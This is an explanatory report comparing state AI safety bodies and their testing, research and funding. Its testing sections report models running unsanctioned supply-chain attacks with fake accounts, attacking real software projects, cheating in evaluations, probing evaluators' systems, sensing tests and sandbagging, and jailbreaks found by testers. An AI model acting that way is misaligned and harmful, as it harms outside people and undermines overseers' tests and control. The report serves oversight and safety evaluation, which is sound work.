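# Institutional models for state AI safety bodies: evaluator, regulator, laboratory or standards body

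## What is a state AI safety body, and what do governments choose between?

A state AI safety body is a public body whose main task is to understand or reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many are called "AI safety institutes". Most can only ask companies to cooperate, but the European AI Office can fine them. More than a dozen governments have set up such bodies since November 2023. With few precedents to copy, they have made different choices about what the body does, which harms it covers, where it sits within the state and what it can compel.

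State AI safety bodies began in Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of its international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, this was the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan followed in February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) traces its founding to the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort Japan had led as G7 president to agree rules of conduct for advanced AI. The European AI Office arose separately, from an AI law the EU had been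 working on since 2021. The European Commission created the office in January 2024 to help apply that law.

Two of these bodies have since changed their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US center, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The last change fits an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

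### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Where the frontier starts depends partly on the definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines it by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training computing power. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. A numerical threshold is easier to apply, but a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model that falls below it.

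An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In evaluations that it described in May 2024, the UK institute examined whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act as autonomous agents in ways that people would struggle to control. It also examined whether users could get round the models' safeguards. In red teaming, a related practice, people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

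Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters because the developer can still fix or withhold the model, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are on the internet. For example, before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic gave it to the UK institute to test, and the US institute saw the results.

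Nearly all of this testing has depended on voluntary access, in which a developer lets a state body test its model although no law requires it to. The US institute signed voluntary access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, cite press reports that some developers had failed to cooperate with the UK institute, though the institute denied this. They also suspect that being part of government helps an institute negotiate, because a company that refuses may face stricter measures.

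A standard is an agreed written method or requirement that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Specialised organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization usually write standards, and they work slowly because they consult widely. Araujo and colleagues separate the stage of developing a standard, in which good practice is identified and written down, from the stage of setting it, in which that text becomes a rule that others act on, often with some force.

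A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or apply binding rules and to penalise breaches. An arm's-length body is funded by the government, but ministers do not direct it day to day. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of July 2026, describes a reorganisation that used this arrangement for one body but not for another. A new agency will run civil service recruitment and pensions at arm's length, while the UK institute moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

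### Four models

An evaluator tests AI systems and reports its findings to the government, the developer or the public. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to this type. It tests leading models before and after release, and in mid-2026 it said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

A laboratory produces new knowledge, such as better ways to measure a model's abilities or to keep it under control. It can do the research itself or pay others to do it. A fair example is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, an existing research centre that Singapore designated as its AI safety institute in May 2024. Araujo and colleagues list research as its only activity, though they found too little public information to tell how far the centre had changed its work.

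A standards body writes down how others should test, secure or manage AI systems. The US center is the closest example because it is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. The center's remit includes developing security guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In late 2026 NIST was taking public comments on its draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

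The European AI Office is the one clear regulator. In the decision that founded it, the European Commission (2024) envisaged a key role for the office in "investigations and testing, enforcement". The office now supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

Real bodies mix these models. The US center has standards in its name, but much of its published work consists of evaluations, including assessments of AI models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The UK institute runs a research programme and has over £15 million to award in grants. It is also moving into standards. The British government said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. In the European AI Office, one unit develops testing frameworks while another investigates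 companies and administers sanctions, as TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?* explains. The labels are therefore most useful for asking which task gets the staff and money when a body cannot do everything.

### The first wave, as it looked in 2024

Araujo and colleagues gave the standard description of the early institutes in October 2024. They counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body, and identified Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave" whose institutes shared a design. All three were technical government bodies, with AI specialists doing the central work. They concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other departments.

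None of the three institutes had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues thought this an advantage, because such powers bring procedure and political conflict, and the institutes needed to hire quickly and keep up with a fast-moving technology. They grouped the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation with other governments and industry, and evaluations were central to each. But only Britain had published substantial test results. The US institute had about a dozen staff, $10 million and detailed plans, and Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development.

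Two years on, the lack of regulatory powers is the feature that has changed least. In his November 2026 statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation, and the US center still relies on voluntary agreements.

The shared focus on safety has weakened, above all in the United States. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out the center's remit, lists testing for dangerous capabilities alongside tasks that have more to do with national advantage. The center is to assess international competition, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help secure US dominance of international standards. A body can pursue those aims and still test models well, but safety is now only part of its job.

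Other details are also out of date. Araujo and colleagues placed the UK institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government has since divided that department's functions among other departments. They also noted that Britain left setting standards to a hub under the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, but the UK institute now has a part in setting them. The US center has moved from plans to published assessments. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) lists research among the Japanese institute's purposes, alongside standards and evaluation methods.

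### What a government has to decide

Governments make five choices that distinguish these bodies, and the first is what the body does. Testing frontier models requires scarce specialists and access to the models, so not every country can test them in the same depth. Araujo and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to develop the tests, and Japan, perhaps along with Canada and the EU, to draw on their work.

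A government must also decide how broad the body's mandate should be. The US center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The UK institute also researches cyber misuse, along with whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they could escape human control, how they influence people's views, and how society can withstand their wide adoption. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also cover copyright. Some critics of the early institutes objected that a narrow focus neglects fairness and bias, while others worried that it neglects innovation and competitiveness. The usual defence is that health, finance and other sectors already had their own agencies, while frontier models did not.

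Governments also choose a host, which is the ministry, agency or university that houses the body. This choice strongly influences whom the body can hire, what secrets it can see and what other work is done alongside it.

Distance from ministers is a separate matter, because two bodies inside government can have very different freedom to speak. According to the British statement of 30 November, the prime minister had asked the UK institute to publish, that afternoon, a letter briefing him on growing risks. An institute that close to the prime minister can get his attention, but it is less clear what would happen to a letter he did not want published.

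The last choice is whether to give the body power to enforce. A body with legal powers does not have to depend on companies' goodwill, but companies may be more guarded with a tester that can punish them for what it finds. Araujo and colleagues, writing before the European AI Office had much of a record, thought that in most countries an institute would do better without regulatory duties.

The table compares ten bodies. It describes the last six as they were at their launch, designation or announcement, on the date in the final column. Some of those details may have changed since, as Britain's did in 2026.

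| Body | Host | Main functions | Harms covered | Legal powers over developers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Evaluation, research, grants | Cyber misuse, loss of control, influence on people, resilience of society | None; voluntary access | Nov 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Evaluation, guidelines, voluntary standards | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models | None; voluntary agreements | Nov 2026 |
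| EU: European AI Office | European Commission | Supervision, codes of practice, testing | Systemic risks of general-purpose models; also copyright and transparency | Can investigate and fine, since 2 August 2026 | Aug 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, guides, standards | Broad: security, privacy, fairness, misinformation | None | Jul 2026 |
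| Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluation, research, policy | Misuse, loss of control, technical failure | None of its own | Nov 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University | Research, testing methods | Safety of models and of AI-made content | None | May 2024 |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research, partly through grants | Risks of advanced AI | None | Nov 2024 |
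| France: INESIA | Joint body of existing agencies, under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Evaluation, research | National security risks, reliability of AI systems | None of its own | Jan 2025 |
| India: AI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and IT | Research through a network of universities | Broad: bias, deepfakes, privacy | None | Jan 2025 |
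| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitoring, testing, advice to regulators | Emerging risks and harms of advanced AI | None | Nov 2025 |

An entry under "evaluation" can mean anything from a large team with early access to frontier models to a written guide for companies. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were, as of August 2026, to govern frontier AI. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, verification, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements on some indicators, including incident and near-miss reporting. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss tests that governments run in secret, but it suggests that countries have found it easier to set up an institute than to acquire the ability to check a frontier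 model.

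## What does a government gain by testing models with its own staff?

A government that tests models itself does not have to rely on developers' claims about what the models can do. Britain has gone furthest with this approach. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK institute AISI, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Such research requires a large specialist staff, and AISI can still examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

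### How a pre-deployment test works

A test starts with an access agreement. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share frontier models with the institute before deployment, as Marta Granados Hernández wrote in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Developers usually surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests. Testers who run into those filters learn how well the filters work, but not what the model could do without them. For several of its cyber tests in 2026, the institute therefore used versions with the filters switched off.

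The testers then choose which risks within the institute's remit to examine. Many of the tests measure a model's capability, or what it can do, but the institute also tests propensity, or what a model tends to do without being asked. In April 2026, for example, AISI updated its method for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Automated tasks come next, and software can set and mark them. The simplest are sets of hundreds of questions. These are quick to run, but a model that answers network security questions well may still be unable to break into a network. Harder tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work as an agent. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it has to find a protected piece of data. In a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, it has to carry out a multi-step attack.

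These ranges have had to become harder as models improved. AISI built a range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company network, for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its designers did not plant a way in, so a model had to find a weakness for itself. Both Astra models, which OpenAI makes, succeeded.

Scores from such tasks are easy to misread. A limit on how much computing an agent may use can hide a model's full ability, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it treats its counts as minimums because its software for detecting cheating can miss cases. AISI reports that in one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service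 to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Testers therefore need to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score.

Expert red-teamers attack the models' safeguards, mainly looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Needing hours of expert work may not remain much of an obstacle, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

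Some questions require human participants. To learn how persuasive a chatbot is, researchers must let people talk to it and measure whether their views change. The institute ran large experiments of this kind and published the results in the journal *Science* in December 2025. It also worked with the government's Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of how much AI models raise productivity on common workplace tasks. Recruiting participants takes time, so such studies suit questions about AI in general better than questions about a model due for release within days.

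The AI Security Institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to act. Its testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025, according to CEPA. The institute also shares results with the rest of government. It tracks AI's progress in cyber capabilities to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, which publishes advice for businesses.

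The institute publishes part of this work in blog posts and technical reports, and it gives away much of its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and it has since added a library of ready-made tests, tools for isolating AI agents and tools for reading the agents' records. Smaller institutes in other countries can run many of the same tests without writing the code themselves.

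### One test in full: GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the institute tested whether the model would attack outsiders while taking a cyber evaluation. It did so because AI agents had attacked real systems in several incidents that summer, although their testers had asked them only to complete an evaluation. Some had attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

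AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run in Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole outside world, including the computer systems and the people, so Astra could do no real harm. The testers also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block unauthorised activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

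Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though the institute tested it on fewer cases. In a typical run, Astra picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it first built trust with harmless contributions, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem.

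Astra often asked for permission first, but the only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it. It justified its attacks by saying that they would do no harm, that no rule forbade them or that it had no other way to finish the task.

The testers also checked whether Astra had misunderstood its limits. They took the 10 scenarios most likely to set off an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). The samples are small, but so large a fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but a company that relied on them alone would still face some risk.

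These percentages do not predict how often the model would attack in ordinary use, because the scenarios were all cyber evaluations and customers do not normally get the model with its classifiers off. The comparison between models is more informative because it suggests that the newer model is more prone to attack than its predecessors. The test's effect on the product is harder to trace than it was for GPT-5. Testers found specific weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI could repair one by one, but a tendency to overstep limits cannot be repaired so simply.

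### Staff, money and computing

The UK institute's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026. The US center still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The gap may be slightly wider. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million in October 2026, and at that rate the British budget of £66 million is about $89 million.

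The British government has promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), dated 24 October. The Treasury gives this as a single sum, not an annual one, and it equals nearly two years of the institute's current budget.

The US center has had problems besides its small budget. ABC News reported that a director who started in April 2026 lasted only days, and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the center on an acting basis. By August, Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

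The center gets more out of its budget by sharing work with Britain. The two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A joint test gives both governments a result they helped to produce, and the smaller partner does not have to build everything itself.

Testing also requires computing, which costs more as models improve. An agent that can work on a problem for hours uses far more computing than one that stops after a few minutes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers need large budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. The institute has since released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the result is precise or stable enough and continues where it remains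 uncertain.

### What the government gets in return

The clearest gain is knowledge that no single developer has a reason to produce. A company knows its own models best, but it usually cannot examine its rivals' unreleased ones. A state tester can give every company's models the same tasks and track how performance changes. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either estimate implied. The institute said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. Even so, a government that based its cyber defence plans on the November estimate would now be preparing too slowly.

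A government can also use the same tests to judge how long it has to prepare. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. So when testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, officials can estimate when it will appear in open-weight models, whose users no company can cut off. The institute can also test open-weight models after release without anyone's permission.

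State testers can also use secret information. For instance, judging whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous is easier if testers know at which steps real weapons programmes fail, which governments do not freely tell companies. CEPA makes this argument for national institutes in general, and adds that the British-American partnership rests partly on the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement among five English-speaking countries. This benefit is hard to check from outside because governments are least likely to publish the tests that depend most on secrets.

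A government with its own experts can get advice quickly. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave the UK institute access to it. Within a week, according to CEPA, the institute warned in a published evaluation that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. Commissioning an outside study would probably have taken longer.

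Another example is AISI's briefing, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and a lack of reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

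Burnham told the MPs that he had also spoken directly to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. The institute's in-house experts gave him something to compare the companies' advice with.

Testing work also helps a government to recruit. Few employers outside the AI companies can let researchers examine several companies' unreleased models. CEPA reports that hires from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped the institute win the companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute and so is not a neutral judge, credits its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. If he is right, governments that try to copy the institute on a small budget may struggle.

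### Costs and dangers

AI companies can pay far more than a civil service normally does, and they often want to hire the same people who can design a good test of a frontier model. A government can therefore lose a team that took years to build within a few months.

Testers may also have a few weeks or less with a new model, because the developer sets the release date. They can run automated tasks in that time, but a careful study with human participants is much harder to fit in. Developers keep changing their models too, so a result for an early version may not hold for the one that customers receive.

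The institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and it cannot make anyone act on its findings. One team also cannot cover every danger. CEPA points to private and non-profit specialists such as METR, which tests whether models can copy themselves, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour. If many governments build their own testing teams, companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Joint tests and shared software reduce that problem, but they also make governments more likely to miss the same dangers.

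Testing a model's dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, so that it would have the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) said the incident caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

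The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from the NCSC. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. A private tester might have made the same mistake, but when a government's own staff run the test, the government is responsible for any damage to outsiders.

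### Models that suspect a test

More money would ease many of these problems, but it cannot guarantee that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model may recognise that someone is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

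The 96% counts cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It does not measure how often the model was sure, or how often it changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring changes in behaviour by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of its test records for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, as cheema (2026) noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

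A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, or may deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also behave worse than usual because it assumes no real person can get hurt. The institute said the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra test was that the model may have recognised the simulation, which may explain some of the attacks.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for its advice that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. In the July exercise, Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that its targets, who were real people, were simulated. The researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reached the same conclusion, but gave invalid reasons for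 it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

Better-funded testers can build more convincing simulations, but a safe test has to differ from the real world in some way, and a capable model may notice the difference. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. Connecting a test to the real internet removes some of the clues, but Mythos 5 was able to reach outsiders because it had real internet access.

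Testers can partly address this problem by varying how realistic a test looks and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, or by looking for signs of awareness inside the model if the developer grants enough access. AISI has also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Because a model may act differently once people are using it, AISI argues for monitoring AI agents in use, which can stop an agent before it does harm and help investigators work out afterwards what happened.

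## Should the state run a research laboratory or pay others to do the research?

Testing applies a known method to a particular model, while research looks for methods that do not exist yet. If a model fails dangerously once in ten million conversations, an ordinary test will almost certainly miss the failure, so testers cannot tell whether the next model is safer. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is trying to adapt the statistics of rare events to this problem, in one of four Canadian projects announced in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The project may fail, but if it succeeds, testers could use the method on every later model.

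*AI Safety Institutes*, an early essay on the OECD's AI policy site, listed evaluation and foundational research as separate functions of these bodies. A government that wants foundational research can employ researchers, give grants to universities and non-profits, or build a large national laboratory.

### Researchers on the payroll

Like staff testers, staff researchers can work with unreleased models and secret information, and ministers can consult them quickly. The UK institute's own researchers developed an automated jailbreaking technique and compared ways to detect sandbagging.

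Pay is the main obstacle to staffing a state laboratory. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all US government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. The Federation expects some researchers to accept less pay for the freedom to publish and work on fundamental problems, noting that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs despite far lower salaries. This is plausible for a laboratory that lets people choose their problems, but less so for a team that must drop its research whenever a new model arrives for testing.

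Canada began by relying on existing research organisations and is now building a dedicated team. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, advertised for someone to set up an AI Safety Lab within the Council that would evaluate frontier models at scale and develop new benchmarks. The job advertisement, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, closed in June 2026 and listed a salary of C$119,688 to C$168,192.

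### Canada's two streams

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and divided its research into two streams (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). In the investigator-led stream, researchers propose the questions, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation outside the ministry, runs the funding competitions. In the government-directed stream, the National Research Council (NRC) works on official priorities such as cybersecurity and on joint projects with other countries' institutes.

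CIFAR received C$27 million, just over half the money, and awarded C$2.4 million of it to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten were one-year "Catalyst" grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two were larger "Solution Networks" that received C$700,000 each (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). One is working on AI-generated evidence in courts and the other on AI models' bias against dialects.

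The four projects announced in February 2026, including Jiang's, each received C$165,000 for a year. In March, CIFAR added eight Catalyst projects worth over C$1 million in total (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). This brought the number of projects to 24.

The government-directed stream had started 13 projects by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister. The projects include work on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models.

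Early results are modest. Davidson's review of 2025 singles out three projects. The Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, which is closer to testing than to the search for new methods. The other two teams were still developing a tool against disinformation campaigns and safeguards for users of companion chatbots. But the Government of Canada's record of the CIFAR agreement also lists trained researchers among the expected results, and a project can train people even if its main idea fails.

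When researchers choose the questions, they can leave out work that testers need. The March 2026 projects include studies of Indigenous control of data, chatbots that feign empathy and the effect of repeated conversations on political attitudes. These are reasonable subjects for public research, but they will probably not help a tester decide whether a frontier model can escape human control. Officials can use the government-directed stream to fill such gaps.

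Canada promised the institute another C$50 million in its AI strategy of June 2026 (McLauchlan 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The money is for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models (Digital Watch, *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*).

### Britain's grant programmes

The UK institute employs far more researchers than Canada's and also gives grants. Its first grants, for systemic safety, support research on protecting financial markets, health care, energy grids and other parts of society from AI failures. The institute offered seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from the Cambridge research centre C2D3. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists 20 projects under way, which would cost £4 million in total if each received the full amount.

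The institute opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million from the UK government for work on subjects such as AI misuse and stronger safeguards. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a small non-profit may struggle to pay its staff while it waits.

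The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control, is much larger. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and the total later rose to £27 million. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average is about £450,000 a project if the whole £27 million goes to these 60. Recipients can also get computing and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

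The projects vary widely:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They are also studying what happens when designers make a system forget.
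- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also in the coalition. Their money pays for research that the government might not have funded alone. It also gives them a part in the research programme of an institute that tests their models, so the institute needs to keep them out of grant decisions.

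The project's future is uncertain. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026 and promised a second round that summer. The institute has since closed applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Universities find it hard to build a research group on grants that may not be offered the next year.

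### Proposals for a national laboratory

*A New National Purpose*, a June 2023 paper from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel. It would have researched and tested safe AI, and supplied the technical knowledge for a British regulator and eventually an international one. The UK AI Safety Institute, founded that November, took up the testing and some of the research, but there was no AI regulator for it to supply.

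The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a National AI Laboratory for the US Department of Commerce. It would study how to measure AI models, assess their security and advise on export controls. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, which means the government would fund it and set its goals while an outside organisation ran it. The California Institute of Technology manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory under this model. Such a laboratory can offer more competitive pay than a government office.

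The Federation describes a prototype center and a full version. The prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing center with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. The Federation also reports that some centers have drifted from their original purpose, and that closer supervision of the Department of Energy's laboratories led to complaints of micromanagement.

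Another plan from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes enlarging the existing US center, with 80 to 150 technical staff. This would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with the annual cost roughly 7 to 15 times the center's present budget.

Much of this plan concerns secure computing. Some evaluations require a model's full weights, so the government would have to keep a copy on its own machines, where foreign spies could try to steal it. The plan calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, protected against attack by other states, while the Department of Energy's laboratories handle less sensitive work. The facility's computing cluster could be small. The Federation cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models,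 whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. But researchers cited by the Federation say no existing data center is secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new security research as well as chips.

### What $10 million a year buys

Suppose a government has $10 million a year, the budget of the US center, and spends all of it in one of three ways. The assumptions are simple:

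- **Staff:** Each researcher costs $250,000 a year, half of it salary (roughly the top of the Canadian range) and half benefits, management and offices. The average recruit starts six months into the first year. After that, a quarter of the team leaves each year, and each replacement takes six months to arrive.
- **Grants:** Each costs $270,000, about the Challenge Fund's maximum, and pays two junior researchers for a year. Administration takes a tenth of the budget. The government runs one competition a year, and work starts eight months after it opens.
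- **Computing:** Renting a GPU costs $3 an hour.

| Spending | What it buys | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 researchers | 20 person-years of work; perhaps a first tool, and experts who can advise ministers | 160 person-years; several tools or methods, and an experienced team |
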